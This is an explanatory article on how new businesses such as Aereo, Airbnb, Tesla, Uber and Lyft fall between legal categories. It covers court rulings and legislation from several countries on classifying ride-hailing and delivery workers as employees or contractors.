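# Regulatory gaps created by products that straddle legal categories

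## How legal categories work and how a product falls between them

A regulatory gap exists when a product does what a law was written to govern but falls outside the categories the law uses. Most regulation depends on such categories. Employers owe a minimum wage to employees, companies that sell securities must publish information about them, and hotels must pass inspections, while people and firms outside these categories usually have no such duties. Difficulties arise when a product has features of several categories or fits none of them well. The best-known recent cases are the ride-hailing company Uber, the home-rental company Airbnb and crypto tokens. Cable television raised the same problem in the United States in the 1960s, and car dealerships did so some decades earlier.

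Lawmakers name a regulated category, a class of product, person or activity to which the law attaches duties. A court or agency then applies a classification test, a set of questions used to decide whether a particular thing belongs to the category. If it does, the duties apply. The regulator's power is usually limited to the category too, so an agency that supervises hotels has no authority over other businesses.

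*Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Tennessee, which taxes hotel stays. By 2015 people were renting out their homes by the night through websites, and the state's attorney general had to decide who, if anyone, was operating a "hotel". The attorney general concluded that the hosts were the operators because they owned or leased the homes and controlled them, so they had to collect the tax and pay it over. The websites neither owned nor controlled the homes, so they did not have this duty.

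States can treat the same product differently. Some companies keep ownership of the solar panels on a customer's roof and sell the customer the power. In 1988, Florida's courts held that anyone who generates electricity for retail sale, however little, needs a certificate from the state utility commission, which shut out these companies. Iowa's courts decided in 2014 that their state's utility rules did not cover this arrangement.

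Tests also differ in which evidence counts. A judge can go by the product's label or the contract's wording, or can use a functional test, which looks at what the product or relationship does, whatever it is called. Labels are easy to change. Biber and colleagues imagine a taxi firm that sells its cars to its drivers, moves its dispatching to an app, keeps setting the fares, and then announces that it is no longer a taxi company.

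### The typical business behind a rule

People who draft a legal duty have to decide who will hold the permit, who will be inspected and who will pay the fine, and they usually have familiar kinds of business in mind. Fire safety is the clearest example in Biber and colleagues. Paying guests need a way out of a burning building whether they stay in a hotel or a private home, so the same safety standard suits both, but the procedure for enforcing it only suits the hotel. A 500-room hotel has full-time staff who can meet the fire chief and show inspectors round, while a homeowner who rents out a spare bedroom for ten days a year has a job elsewhere and cannot be at home for an inspection during office hours.

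Rules then shape the businesses they govern, which makes the assumption harder to see. By the 1920s American states had given electricity companies a legal monopoly in exchange for controlled prices and a promise to serve every customer who could pay. For about fifty years that bargain favoured large central power stations. Homeowners with solar panels, who both buy and sell power, later had to fit into a system that was not designed for them.

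Many industries change drastically without creating a regulatory mismatch. Netflix displaced video-rental shops and met almost no regulatory resistance. Its mailed DVDs raised the same copyright questions as the shops' stock, and planning rules on traffic and noise did not apply because it had no shops. Big chain stores put many small retailers out of business, but they still needed building permits and had owners whom local authorities could fine. A mismatch arises only when a new business raises a concern that regulators already have, or ought to have, and their existing rules give them no workable way to deal with it.

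Some products fit two legal categories. A syringe prefilled with a drug is both a medicine and a device, so two sets of duties may apply to it, two offices may claim authority, and the manufacturer has an incentive to argue for the lighter set. Other products fit no category, which leaves no agency with the power to act. When companies started to choose advertisements by tracking people's searches, for example, American advertising regulation did not address the practice. Still other products change category with use. A private car may carry paying passengers for a few hours a week, and a house may be a home for most of the year and lodgings for ten days of it. A single classification of the car will be wrong for part of every week. Classifying it by use requires records of each use, and often only the platform has them (the company whose website or app matches providers with customers and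 usually handles payment).

### Four kinds of mismatch and four responses

Biber and colleagues sort mismatches by how the company relates to existing law. In an end-run, a company does much the same thing as its regulated rivals but argues that its technology or business model exempts it from the rules that apply to them. Their example is Uber's dispute with taxi regulators. Some companies go further and adopt business plans that depend on changing the law.

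When a product falls under an exemption, the law is clear. The US Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to discriminate, but under certain conditions it exempts people who rent out part of the home they live in. This exemption was a compromise that got the Act through Congress at a time when homeowners found lodgers through newspaper advertisements. Many Airbnb hosts now qualify for it, in numbers that nobody anticipated.

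Biber and colleagues use "gap" in a narrow sense, to mean a problem that a new business creates and no existing rules address. Early in the twentieth century, for example, Ford sold its cars through legally independent dealers. It could demand more than the contract provided for and threaten to drop a dealer within ninety days, and contract law did little for dealers who had invested in the business. In 1956 Congress gave car dealers a right to sue over bad-faith terminations. Most states also restricted carmakers from selling directly to the public, to keep them from undercutting their own dealers.

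Those state laws later applied to Tesla, which sells its electric cars through its own showrooms and so has no dealers it could mistreat. Biber and colleagues call this kind of case a "solution", in which a product that would leave the public better off is restricted by rules against a danger it does not pose. The label depends a good deal on who applies it. Uber presents itself as a solution, while taxi companies call it an end-run.

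Regulators have four broad responses, and all four have been in use for a long time.

| Response | What the regulator does | Example in Biber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Reads the rules so as to keep the new business out | Some states let Tesla display cars in its showrooms but forbade the staff to quote a price |
| Free pass | Lets the business in and applies the old rules only to the old firms | Other states let Tesla sell directly, often under laws that gave the right to Tesla alone |
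| Old rules | Lets the business in and applies existing law to it | Tennessee made home-rental hosts collect the hotel tax |
| New rules | Writes different rules for the new situation | In the 1970s Congress opened electricity generation to independent producers and made utilities buy their power |

New rules often include a dedicated category for a product that fitted the old categories badly. An agency cannot block a business that plainly fits an exception, and it cannot apply old rules where none exist, so in those cases only a legislature can act without stretching the law.

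### The case for neutrality

To choose among these responses, Biber and colleagues propose a default of organisational neutrality, under which the law neither penalises nor subsidises a company for how it organises itself. A block penalises the newcomer and a free pass subsidises it, so regulators should start from either old rules or new ones. Rules that favour established firms deprive customers of services they would have liked, while rules that favour newcomers lead companies to reorganise just to shed duties. Rules that do not depend on one form of business should also hold up better when the next form appears.

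The default has exceptions. US laws on hazardous waste and coal mining require such large financial guarantees that small firms cannot enter these industries, and Biber and colleagues think this may be right, since somebody must be able to pay for a spill. They also ask whether people who relied on the old rules deserve compensation. Taxi owners, for example, had bought medallions, the tradable permits that cities issued in limited numbers, which then lost value. Biber and colleagues would rather consider a one-off payment to such people than keep an outdated rule to protect them.

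One objection to neutrality is that it takes the old rule as its standard. If that rule no longer does any good, applying it evenly only spreads the burden. An essay in Democracy Journal argues that policymakers should stop "force-fitting new technologies into obsolete categories" and first ask whether the original problem still exists. The Mercatus Center's *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation* argues similarly, from the deregulatory side, that policy should change where technology or competition removes the need for a rule.

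Biber and colleagues accept much of this. They say policymakers should welcome the disruption of an old regime that mainly protected established firms from competition. But then the main question, whether the rule still has a purpose, has to be settled before neutrality applies, and the principle doesn't help settle it. The principle is more useful for something like fire safety, where the purpose is clear and the remaining question is how to apply the rule to a spare bedroom. Even there, an identical rule can be far from neutral in its cost, as the homeowner with the office job would find, and Biber and colleagues concede that perfect neutrality may be hard to achieve.

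### Aereo, which resembled a cable company

The American start-up Aereo designed its whole service around the distinction between public and private transmission in US copyright law. The owner of a television programme has the exclusive right to perform it "publicly", which includes transmitting it to the public, but a private transmission needs no permission. Aereo sold broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee without a licence from the programmes' owners. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a show, a server assigned that person an antenna, tuned it to the broadcast, saved a copy in the person's own folder and began streaming the copy a few seconds later. If two subscribers watched the same show, Aereo used two antennas and made two copies.

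The value of Aereo's system was legal, because each stream went to only one person. It did not improve the picture. In April 2013 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found the system not materially different from one it had upheld in 2008 and refused to stop Aereo. One of the three judges dissented.

The broadcasters had lost a similar argument decades earlier, as Justice Stephen Breyer recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014). In 1968 the Court considered a company that ran cables to people's homes from antennas on hills. It held that the company did not "perform" anything, because it only helped viewers receive what was already on the air. The Court reached the same result in 1974 for a company that brought in signals from hundreds of miles away. Congress reversed both decisions in 1976. It redefined "perform"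 so broadly that even a viewer who turns on a television performs, added the language about transmission to the public, and created a compulsory licence that lets cable systems retransmit broadcasts for set fees.

Breyer, writing for six of the nine justices, admitted that the words of the Act did not clearly separate a performer from a supplier of equipment. He therefore relied on the Act's purpose and on Aereo's "overwhelming likeness" to the cable companies that Congress had meant to reach. One real difference was that the old cable systems sent out a constant signal, while Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber clicked. Breyer wrote that this meant nothing to the subscriber or the broadcaster. The separate copies did not make the service private either, since a person can send friends the same message in one email or in twenty. If separate copies were enough, cable companies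 could install small antennas themselves and stop paying.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting with two colleagues, wanted direct liability to always depend on who chooses the content. A copy shop is not directly liable when a customer copies a protected photograph, because the customer chose it. A video-on-demand service is directly liable because it chooses its own catalogue. Scalia thought Aereo was neither, but was closest to a copy shop that hands out library cards. He called the majority's test "looks-like-cable-TV" and, as quoted by the legal site JD Supra, "guilt by resemblance". He shared the feeling that Aereo's service ought not to be allowed. But the broadcasters could still argue other copyright claims in the lower courts, and he thought Congress should close the loophole if those failed.

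After the Supreme Court likened it to a cable system, Aereo applied for the cable licence. It filed fourteen statements of account and sent in $5,310.74, according to CommLawBlog's *Aereo Loses First Round in Copyright Office* (2014). The US Copyright Office replied on 16 July 2014 that the licence did not cover internet retransmission, as Lorenzetti (2014) reported in *Aereo isn't a cable company, U.S. Copyright Office says*. Next TV's *Copyright Office* reports that the Office considered the licence to be for local services that the Federal Communications Commission regulates as cable systems, and saw nothing in the Supreme Court's decision to change that. In October Judge Alison Nathan, who had ruled for Aereo two years before, granted the broadcasters an injunction. She held that being like a cable system did not make Aereo one, according to Next TV's *Federal Judge Nixes Aereo's Latest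 Strategy*. The company filed for bankruptcy in November.

Aereo therefore had the same duty as a cable company but not the same permission. The two outcomes do not strictly contradict each other. Breyer was interpreting the words "perform publicly" in light of what Congress wanted, while the Copyright Office was interpreting "cable system" by looking at which companies the communications regulator supervised. Aereo's resemblance to a cable company settled the first question but had no bearing on the second. Together, though, the rulings blocked Aereo, which the Supreme Court had not set out to do. It had applied old rules that turned out to make no provision for an internet company.

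Classification by resemblance also makes it hard for the next company to predict how a court will treat its product. Breyer tried to limit the decision by leaving open the status of services whose customers pay mainly for remote storage. He also said that "the public" does not include people who receive a work as its owners, just as a valet who returns cars to their drivers does not supply cars "to the public". This gave cloud-storage firms some reassurance, but they could not know which similarities a later judge would find overwhelming. Fixed tests are more predictable, but engineers can design products to satisfy them, as Aereo did when it built its warehouse of antennas to fit the Second Circuit's test.

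## Deciding whether a ride-hailing driver is an employee

Uber and Lyft describe themselves as software companies that put drivers in touch with passengers. If a court accepts that description, much of the law on transport and work does not apply. The company would need no taxi licence, and the drivers would be running their own small businesses, so nobody would owe them a minimum wage. Courts have had to decide both whether the company itself provides transport and whether it employs the drivers. A company can provide transport without employing its drivers, as many minicab firms do.

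### Transport company or software intermediary

In October 2014 a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition. The service used non-professional drivers in their own cars, and neither they nor Uber held the licences that the city's taxi rules required. The Spanish judge asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how to classify the service, and it answered in *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017).

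The classification mattered because EU law lets a member state restrict an "information society service" from another EU country only for a few listed reasons, such as public health or consumer protection. An information society service is one that a company normally provides for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the customer's individual request. Uber operated from the Netherlands and wanted this protection from national restrictions, which does not extend to transport.

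The court concluded that Uber's app was an integral part of a larger service whose main component was transport. The judges agreed with Uber that passing booking details between a passenger and a driver is in principle a separate service from driving the passenger somewhere, and that taken alone it fits the definition of an online service. But without the app, these drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have found them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. It set at least the maximum fare, took the passenger's money before paying the driver a share, and exercised some control over the cars and the drivers' conduct, which could extend to excluding drivers.

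Uber therefore lost its protection, but the court did not say that it needed a taxi licence. The EU had no common rules on this kind of urban transport, so each member state could write its own. In April 2018 the court ruled that France could make such a service a crime without first notifying the European Commission of the draft law. Neither ruling decided whether the drivers were employees. The reasoning depends on how much influence the company has, so a platform that let drivers set their own fares and did not police their work would have a better claim to be an intermediary.

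### Control and economic dependence

Being classified as an employee is worth a lot of money. In California, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, meal breaks, reimbursement for work expenses, workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. Independent contractors are entitled to almost none of these.

The usual classification test depends on who controls the work. It comes from accident law, where judges had to decide when a business should pay for harm its workers did to others, and the power to supervise was an obvious criterion. Twentieth-century lawmakers then borrowed the distinction between employees and contractors for statutes with a different purpose, protecting the workers themselves.

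In *S. G. Borello & Sons, Inc. v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a cucumber grower who had no injury insurance for fifty migrant harvesters. The harvesters had signed a printed contract calling them "share farmers" and independent contractors. They set their own hours, brought their own tools, worked without a supervisor and took half of the proceeds. They looked independent under a strict control test, and a lower court had held that they were.

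Five of the seven judges held that the cucumber pickers were employees. The grower controlled the whole operation from planting to sale, and there was only one way to pick the cucumbers, so paying by results made a supervisor unnecessary. The court kept control as the main question but told judges to also weigh a list of secondary factors and consider whom the statute was meant to protect. The label in the contract would not decide the matter, and the company would have to prove that a worker was a contractor.

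American federal courts had moved the same way in the 1940s. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum-wage law, they apply an "economic reality" test, which asks whether workers depend on the company for a living or are really in business for themselves. Relevant facts include how much workers have invested in equipment and whether they can increase their profit through good management, as opposed to longer hours.

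Ride-hailing drivers are hard to classify under either test because their work has some of the usual signs of employment but not others. The platform sets the price, monitors drivers through passengers' ratings and can close ("deactivate") a driver's account, which is very close to dismissal. But it sets no shifts, and drivers can stop for the day at any moment without asking. Most employers control both when and how people work. A platform with enough drivers logged in can let them choose their hours, because no individual's schedule matters much to the service.

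### A Lyft driver under the Borello factors

Alejandra Maciel drove for Lyft in San Francisco for six weeks in 2013, between 5 and 20 hours a week, alongside another job. She completed about 30 rides a week. Lyft closed her account when her average rating came to 4.54 stars out of five, which put her in the bottom 5 percent of drivers. She and another former driver, Patrick Cotter, sued for the pay and expenses an employee would have received. Both sides asked Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to decide the drivers' status without a trial, and he worked through the Borello factors in *Cotter v. Lyft, Inc.* (2015).

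| Factor | Maciel's situation | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Right to control how the work is done | Lyft gave instructions on cleaning, music and routes, and reprimanded her for driving with her husband in the car | Employee |
| Right to dismiss without cause | Lyft could bar a driver "for any or no reason" | Employee (strong evidence) |
| Freedom over hours and place | She chose when and where to drive and could refuse rides | Contractor |
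| Skill | The work needed no special skill | Employee |
| Part of the company's regular business | Lyft could not exist without drivers | Employee |
| Tools | She supplied the car, but people often own one anyway | Unclear |
| Payment | Lyft paid by the ride, and she could not negotiate the rate or Lyft's 20 percent fee | Unclear |
| What the parties believed | The terms of service described an independent contractor | Contractor (not decisive) |

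Lyft first argued, half-heartedly, that drivers worked only for their passengers and that the company merely provided an app. Chhabria called this "obviously wrong". Lyft advertised rides to the public, and its own guide described people as "driving for Lyft". The company's terms of service disclaimed any control over drivers, but the guide told them to greet every passenger with a smile and a fist bump. Lyft said the guide's instructions were only suggestions, but Chhabria noted that most were worded as commands and that Lyft reserved the right to penalise drivers who ignored them.

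More rows in the table favour Maciel than Lyft, and Lyft had the burden of proof, but Chhabria still refused to declare her an employee. The weight of each factor depends on how it combines with the others, so counting them doesn't settle the question. Under California law, a jury has to weigh them unless every reasonable juror would reach the same result. Earlier cases also supported both sides. California appeal courts had upheld findings that couriers were employees although they could turn down any job and, in one case, also drove for competitors. But FedEx drivers had won without a trial only because FedEx controlled their appearance, vehicles and schedules in great detail, which Lyft did not do.

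The drivers also differed from one another. Cotter worked at Facebook, gave 173 rides in about four months and described driving for Lyft on his résumé as a "hobby". Chhabria thought a person who drove 50 hours a week to feed a family looked very much like the kind of worker the legislature had always meant to protect, though both drivers would have used the same app under the same terms. The jury, Chhabria wrote, would be "handed a square peg and asked to choose between two round holes". Chhabria suggested that perhaps drivers above a certain number of hours should count as employees, or that drivers perhaps needed a new category with its own protections. Only the legislature could make either change, and until it did, courts would have to keep using a test the judge called "outmoded".

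In *O'Connor v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused Uber's request for a ruling that its drivers were independent contractors. California has since adopted a stricter test for classifying workers as contractors and then, by ballot measure, exempted app-based drivers from it.

### The written contract in Uber v Aslam

British law already had something like the intermediate category that Chhabria wondered about. A "worker" there can be either an employee or a self-employed person who agrees to do work personally for someone other than a client or customer. Two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, brought a test case to establish that they were workers when Uber had about 40,000 drivers in the United Kingdom. They won at every level, ending with the UK Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Uber BV and others v Aslam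 and others* (2021).

Uber's defence relied on its paperwork. A Dutch company, Uber BV, owned the app, while Uber London held the licence to operate private hire cars. According to Uber, each ride was a contract between driver and passenger, Uber London was the driver's booking agent, and Uber BV collected the fare for the driver and kept 20 percent as a service fee. But the drivers had no written contract with Uber London, so the judges had to infer one from what the parties did. They found that Uber London sold the ride to the passenger and engaged the driver to carry it out.

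That would have been enough to decide the case, but Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, also considered how much weight courts should generally give written terms. Ten years earlier the same court had looked past the contracts of some car cleaners because the terms did not match how they worked. Uber argued that courts could disregard a contract only when it was inconsistent with the facts, and one judge in the court below had agreed. This was the hardest legal point in the case, because a well-drafted contract can describe the working arrangements accurately and still put them in the wrong legal category.

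Leggatt answered that the drivers were claiming rights created by legislation, not by the contract. Parliament gave those rights to people who have little say over their pay and conditions, or over the written terms, because they depend on someone who controls their work. If judges began with the written terms, Uber could in effect decide whether the minimum wage applied to it by how it wrote the contract. The legislation also voids any agreement to give up these rights, and Leggatt read the clauses denying that Uber controlled its drivers as an attempt to make drivers give them up.

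Leggatt then emphasised five facts about the work, including that Uber set the fare and the contract terms. Drivers could charge less than the fare, but the discount was deducted from their own earnings, and they could not negotiate the terms. Once logged in, drivers were also less free than they appeared. They did not learn a passenger's destination until pick-up, and if they refused too many trips, Uber logged them off for ten minutes, which an internal company document called a "penalty".

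Uber also controlled drivers through ratings, which it used to warn drivers and eventually to drop those whose average stayed too low. On most websites customers use ratings to choose a seller, but Uber's passengers did not choose their driver. Finally, Uber kept drivers and passengers from dealing with each other beyond the single trip. Neither could see the other's contact details, and the app generated an "invoice" from driver to passenger that it never sent to the passenger. Drivers could not build up regular customers or charge more for better service, so they could earn more only by working longer hours.

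The drivers' freedom to choose their hours did not defeat their claim, because casual waiters and fruit pickers may owe an employer nothing between jobs and still be workers while they are on one. Uber also pointed out that licensing rules required some of its controls. Leggatt thought this, if anything, weakened Uber's case, since it suggested that the law did not allow Uber London to be a mere agent.

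Worker status brings the minimum wage, paid annual leave and the whistleblower protection that Aslam had originally needed, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber driver Yaseen Aslam on his Supreme Court battle*. Unlike employees, workers in Britain cannot claim unfair dismissal or redundancy pay. A driver whom Uber deactivates therefore has much weaker remedies than a dismissed employee, although the threat of deactivation was part of the evidence for worker status. The judges also held that the drivers were working whenever they were logged in, inside their licensed area and willing to accept trips. Uber had argued that only time with a passenger should count.

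### France and New Zealand

In March 2020, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that an Uber driver was an employee. The driver could not build up a clientele or set fares, and Uber could disconnect a driver who refused three trips. French courts have since ruled that some other drivers are employees and others are not, depending on the evidence about their working conditions.

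In *Rasier Operations BV and Others v E Tū Incorporated and Another* (2025), decided on 17 November, all five judges of New Zealand's Supreme Court held that four drivers, represented by two unions, were employees. New Zealand had no general equivalent of the British worker category, so the drivers had to be either contractors or full employees with sick leave, parental leave and the right to bargain collectively. The statute required judges to determine the "real nature of the relationship".

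The judges rejected Uber's claim to be only an intermediary. Uber offers the passenger a fare, the passenger accepts it, and neither driver nor passenger can really select the other, so a passenger could not reasonably think that the driver was the seller. The judges disagreed about the contract. Three gave no weight to "take it or leave it" terms that disguised the reality. The other two gave some weight to the parties' shared intention to avoid employment, the drivers' freedom over hours and their ownership of the cars, but thought that Uber's control and the drivers' inability to develop businesses of their own outweighed these factors. All five agreed that unequal bargaining power does not widen the legal meaning of "employee", though it may explain why a contract is misleading.

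RNZ's *Uber drivers' Supreme Court decision could collapse gig economy, business groups say* (2025) reported business groups' warning about the ruling. But Parliament was already considering a bill. After the unions won in the lower courts, the government had promised to protect contractor status where the parties had agreed to it, according to Deloitte's *Employee contractor debate reignited*. The Parliament of New Zealand's *Employment Relations Amendment Act 2026* (2026) took effect on 21 February 2026, three months after the judgment.

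The Act excludes "specified contractors" from the definition of employee. To qualify, the worker must have a written agreement that says they are an independent contractor or not an employee, and must have had a reasonable chance to take independent advice before signing it. The worker must also be free to work for others. The company must either set no required hours or let the worker subcontract the job, and it may not end the arrangement because the worker turns down extra work. If any of these conditions isn't met, the old test applies.

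A ride-hailing company can meet most of the conditions without changing much. The list omits fares, ratings and route instructions, which weighed heavily in the Uber decision. The written label, to which three of the judges gave no weight, is now the first requirement. The condition on refusing work is the most likely to cause trouble, if a platform closes the accounts of drivers who decline too many trips.

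The old test still applies to workers who had already started proceedings. Others can use it to claim for the period before 21 February 2026, going back up to six years, as the law firm Lane Neave's *The gateway test* explains. Drivers may therefore still be able to get back pay under the Supreme Court's ruling, even where it no longer governs their current status.

### A federal rule that changes with the government

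In the United States, the federal test has changed without a new statute. The Labor Department enforces the Fair Labor Standards Act and publishes its own reading of the economic reality test. The latest version, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), came out on 19 November 2026. It replaces regulations from 2024 and puts more emphasis on two "core" factors, the company's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss, according to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026).

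The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, welcomed the rule as a return to the clarity of the first Trump administration's version, with more worked examples. The Biden administration had withdrawn that version. *DOL flips independent contractor switch back with new final rule* (Golden, 2026) reports that Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling also promised greater clarity. But this is the third such rule in six years, so a company that designs its contracts around it has reason to expect a fourth.

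For ride-hailing drivers, two core factors are not obviously easier to apply than eight. A judge who focuses on control over hours will see a contractor, while one who focuses on control over fares and deactivation will see an employee. Profit is also open to different readings. In New Zealand, Uber argued that drivers managed their own expenses and could take advantage of its incentives, whereas Leggatt found that drivers could earn more only by working longer. The rule also concerns federal law, so states can keep stricter tests.

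### What a judgment settles

A top court can settle how judges must decide whether someone is a worker. Since Aslam, British tribunals may not start from the written contract, in Uber cases or many others. But whether a particular group of people are workers depends on facts, which keep changing while the case goes through the courts. In 2021 the British judges were ruling on Uber's practices in 2016. In New Zealand the unions won their first judgment in October 2022 and their last in November 2025, and even the last ruling technically covered only four drivers (Newstalk ZB, *Uber drivers win battle for employee status in landmark Supreme Court case*).

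This lets a losing company argue that the judgment describes a business it no longer runs. On the day of the British ruling, Uber said the ruling concerned "a small group of drivers using the Uber app in 2016", according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*. Uber said it had since changed its model so that drivers could now see a trip's price and destination. Hiding the destination had been part of the evidence against the company.

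In March 2021 Uber announced that it would treat its British drivers as workers, with holiday pay and a minimum wage. It counted working time only from when a driver accepted a trip, although the Supreme Court had also included time spent waiting for one. The court's finding on waiting time depended partly on the evidence. Uber had argued that logged-in drivers could take jobs from a rival operator, but it offered no proof, and the court treated the possibility as largely theoretical. The question is harder for drivers who do run two apps at once, since two companies could owe the minimum wage for the same hour.

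Changes like these are not always evasion. Under a functional test, a company has to change the work itself, not just its label, and a driver who can see the fare and refuse a bad trip without a penalty is better off. But the company chooses which fact to change, and will naturally choose the one that costs it least. The food-delivery firm Deliveroo gave its British riders a contractual right to send a substitute shortly before a hearing on their status in 2017. Few riders used it, but the panel found that the right was genuine. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court upheld the decision that the riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade-union rights, and Deliveroo could continue to set the fees.

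Many cases never reach a judgment. In Cotter v. Lyft, the drivers' lawyers filed a *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, and the case settled, so no jury had to decide whether the drivers were employees or independent contractors. Objectors to a proposed settlement complained that it ignored what drivers would lose if Lyft kept treating them as contractors. A single part-time driver usually has too little money at stake to justify a lawsuit, so lawyers bring these claims for whole classes of drivers. It is difficult to give one answer for a class that includes both Cotter and a driver who works 50 hours a week.

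## Presumptions of employment and special statuses for drivers

Legislators have tried to shorten disputes over drivers' status in two opposite ways, and California adopted both within fourteen months. One is a rebuttable presumption, under which the law treats a driver as an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The other is a separate category for app-based drivers, which gives them some but not all of an employee's protections.

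### The ABC test in California

Dynamex, a same-day courier firm, turned its employed drivers into independent contractors in 2004, and the drivers sued. In 2018 the Supreme Court of California thought that a long list of factors like Borello's made it hard to know a worker's status in advance and easy for a company to arrange the facts in its favour. The court adopted the "ABC" test, already used in other states, for California's wage orders, which cover the minimum wage, overtime and breaks (Justia, *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*, 2018).

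The test presumes that every worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, which Steptoe's *California Narrows Definition of Independent Contractor, Upends 30 Year Old Test* sets out.

| Prong | What the company must prove | How a ride-hailing company fares |
|---|---|---|
| A | The worker is free from its control and direction, both under the contract and in fact | Disputed: drivers choose their hours, but the company sets fares and can close accounts |
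| B | The work is outside the usual course of its business | Fails: it sells rides, and drivers provide them |
| C | The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind | Fails for most drivers, who have no clients of their own |

If the company fails any one prong, the worker is an employee. In Cotter v. Lyft, the court had to apply Borello, under which the fact that Lyft could not exist without drivers was only one consideration among eight. Under prong B, that fact alone is enough to make the drivers employees, even if they choose their own hours. The Dynamex judges illustrated prong B with two examples. A plumber who fixes a leak in a shop is working outside the shop's business, while a seamstress who sews dresses at home for a clothing manufacturer is doing work that is part of the manufacturer's business.

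Dynamex applied only to the wage orders. In September 2019 the state legislature passed Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), which extended the test to the rest of the Labor Code and to unemployment insurance, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5*.

When the law took effect in January 2020, Uber and Lyft did not reclassify their drivers. Uber instead changed its app to show Californian drivers the destination before they accepted a trip and to let some of them ask for a multiple of the standard fare. These changes helped its case on prong A, but no change to the app could help on prong B while the company sold rides. Uber argued that it sold technology to drivers. The state and three of its cities sued, and in August 2020 Judge Ethan Schulman found that argument hopeless and ordered both companies to treat drivers as employees. The companies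 threatened to suspend their services in California. An appeal court put the order on hold, then upheld it on 22 October, twelve days before voters replaced the rule for drivers.

So nobody knows what the ABC test would have done to ride-hailing, but it did affect many other people. Prong B catches a freelance writer who sells articles to a magazine, because publishing articles is the magazine's business. AB5 therefore came with more than 50 exemptions, by the National Law Review's count, and a second bill rewrote them in September 2020. Writers had at first lost their exemption if they sold more than 35 pieces a year to one publication, and the second bill dropped that limit. The strictness that made the test hard for Uber to escape also caught people who were clearly independent, and each exemption reopened the argument about who fits a category.

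The most-cited estimate of AB5's effect on jobs comes from *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (2024), by Liya Palagashvili and colleagues at the Mercatus Center. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare occupations that the law covered in California with the same occupations in other states. Self-employment in the covered occupations fell by 10.5 percent on average and total employment by 4.4 percent. Total employment would have held steady if companies had simply hired their contractors, so they conclude that the law destroyed work. Supporters of AB5 can reply that it came into force two months before the pandemic, which hit performers and beauticians especially hard and closed California for longer than many other states. Comparing states removes only part of that effect. The estimate is also poor evidence about drivers, because the ride-hailing companies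 did not comply with the law.

### Spain's riders law

Spain limited its presumption of employment to delivery work. In 2020 its Supreme Court held that a courier for the delivery app Glovo was an employee, and in May 2021 the government, after a deal with unions and employers' associations, wrote the substance of that ruling into the Workers' Statute. The "riders law" presumes that people who deliver goods are employees if a company organises, directs or controls their work, even indirectly or implicitly, through an algorithm on a digital platform. A separate clause gives works councils in every industry the right to know the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. The presumption does not cover ride-hailing, where most Spanish drivers already worked for licensed car fleets.

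The delivery companies reacted differently. Deliveroo left Spain in November 2021. Just Eat employed its riders and signed a collective agreement with the two main unions. Glovo redesigned its app so that couriers could log in when they liked and adjust their fee, and argued that they were now truly self-employed. It kept most of them as freelancers for nearly four more years, and began moving them to employment in 2025, after inspectors imposed a series of fines and prosecutors opened a criminal case. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

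Unions can cite the thousands of couriers who now have contracts and sick pay, while the platforms can cite Deliveroo's departure and the riders who demonstrated against the law because they wanted to stay freelance. The episode shows most clearly that a presumption works slowly against a company willing to contest it. Glovo's competitors paid social security contributions from 2021 while Glovo did not, and inspectors had to build a new case for each version of the app.

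### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, the Platform Work Directive, extends the presumption of employment to all 27 member states and to all kinds of platform work, from taxi rides to translation. It applies to platforms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It excludes services whose main purpose is sharing assets, such as renting out a home on Airbnb.

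A driver can invoke the presumption by starting proceedings before a court or an authority, for example to claim holiday pay, and a union can do so where national law allows it. A national authority that suspects misclassification must also take action itself. The presumption applies once the court or authority finds "facts indicating direction and control". These might include an app that sets the price or ranks drivers by their acceptance rate. The directive requires judges to look at how the work is done, including the use of algorithms, whatever the contract calls the relationship. The platform then has to prove that the relationship is not employment as that country defines it. The presumption does not cover tax, criminal or social security cases unless a member state chooses to extend it. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, it applies only from that date.

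The Platform Work Directive has no list of qualifying facts because the negotiators could not agree on one. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* traces the drafts. The European Commission proposed in 2021 that a platform meeting two of five criteria should be presumed an employer. The member states' governments wanted three of seven. The European Parliament wanted no criteria, so that everyone working through a platform would be presumed an employee from the start. The final text sets out how courts should proceed but leaves each country to write its own presumption, based on its own concept of employment.

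A Wolters Kluwer blog post objects that this may help drivers very little. A presumption is useful when it lets people prove something easy instead of something hard. Evidence that an app sets pay and supervises the work may already be enough to win an ordinary employment case, so a driver who can trigger the presumption hardly needs it. Drivers must also invoke the presumption themselves, at some expense and at the risk that the platform will close their account. An unconditional presumption would avoid both problems, and the blog post argues that a country may still choose one because the directive sets only a minimum.

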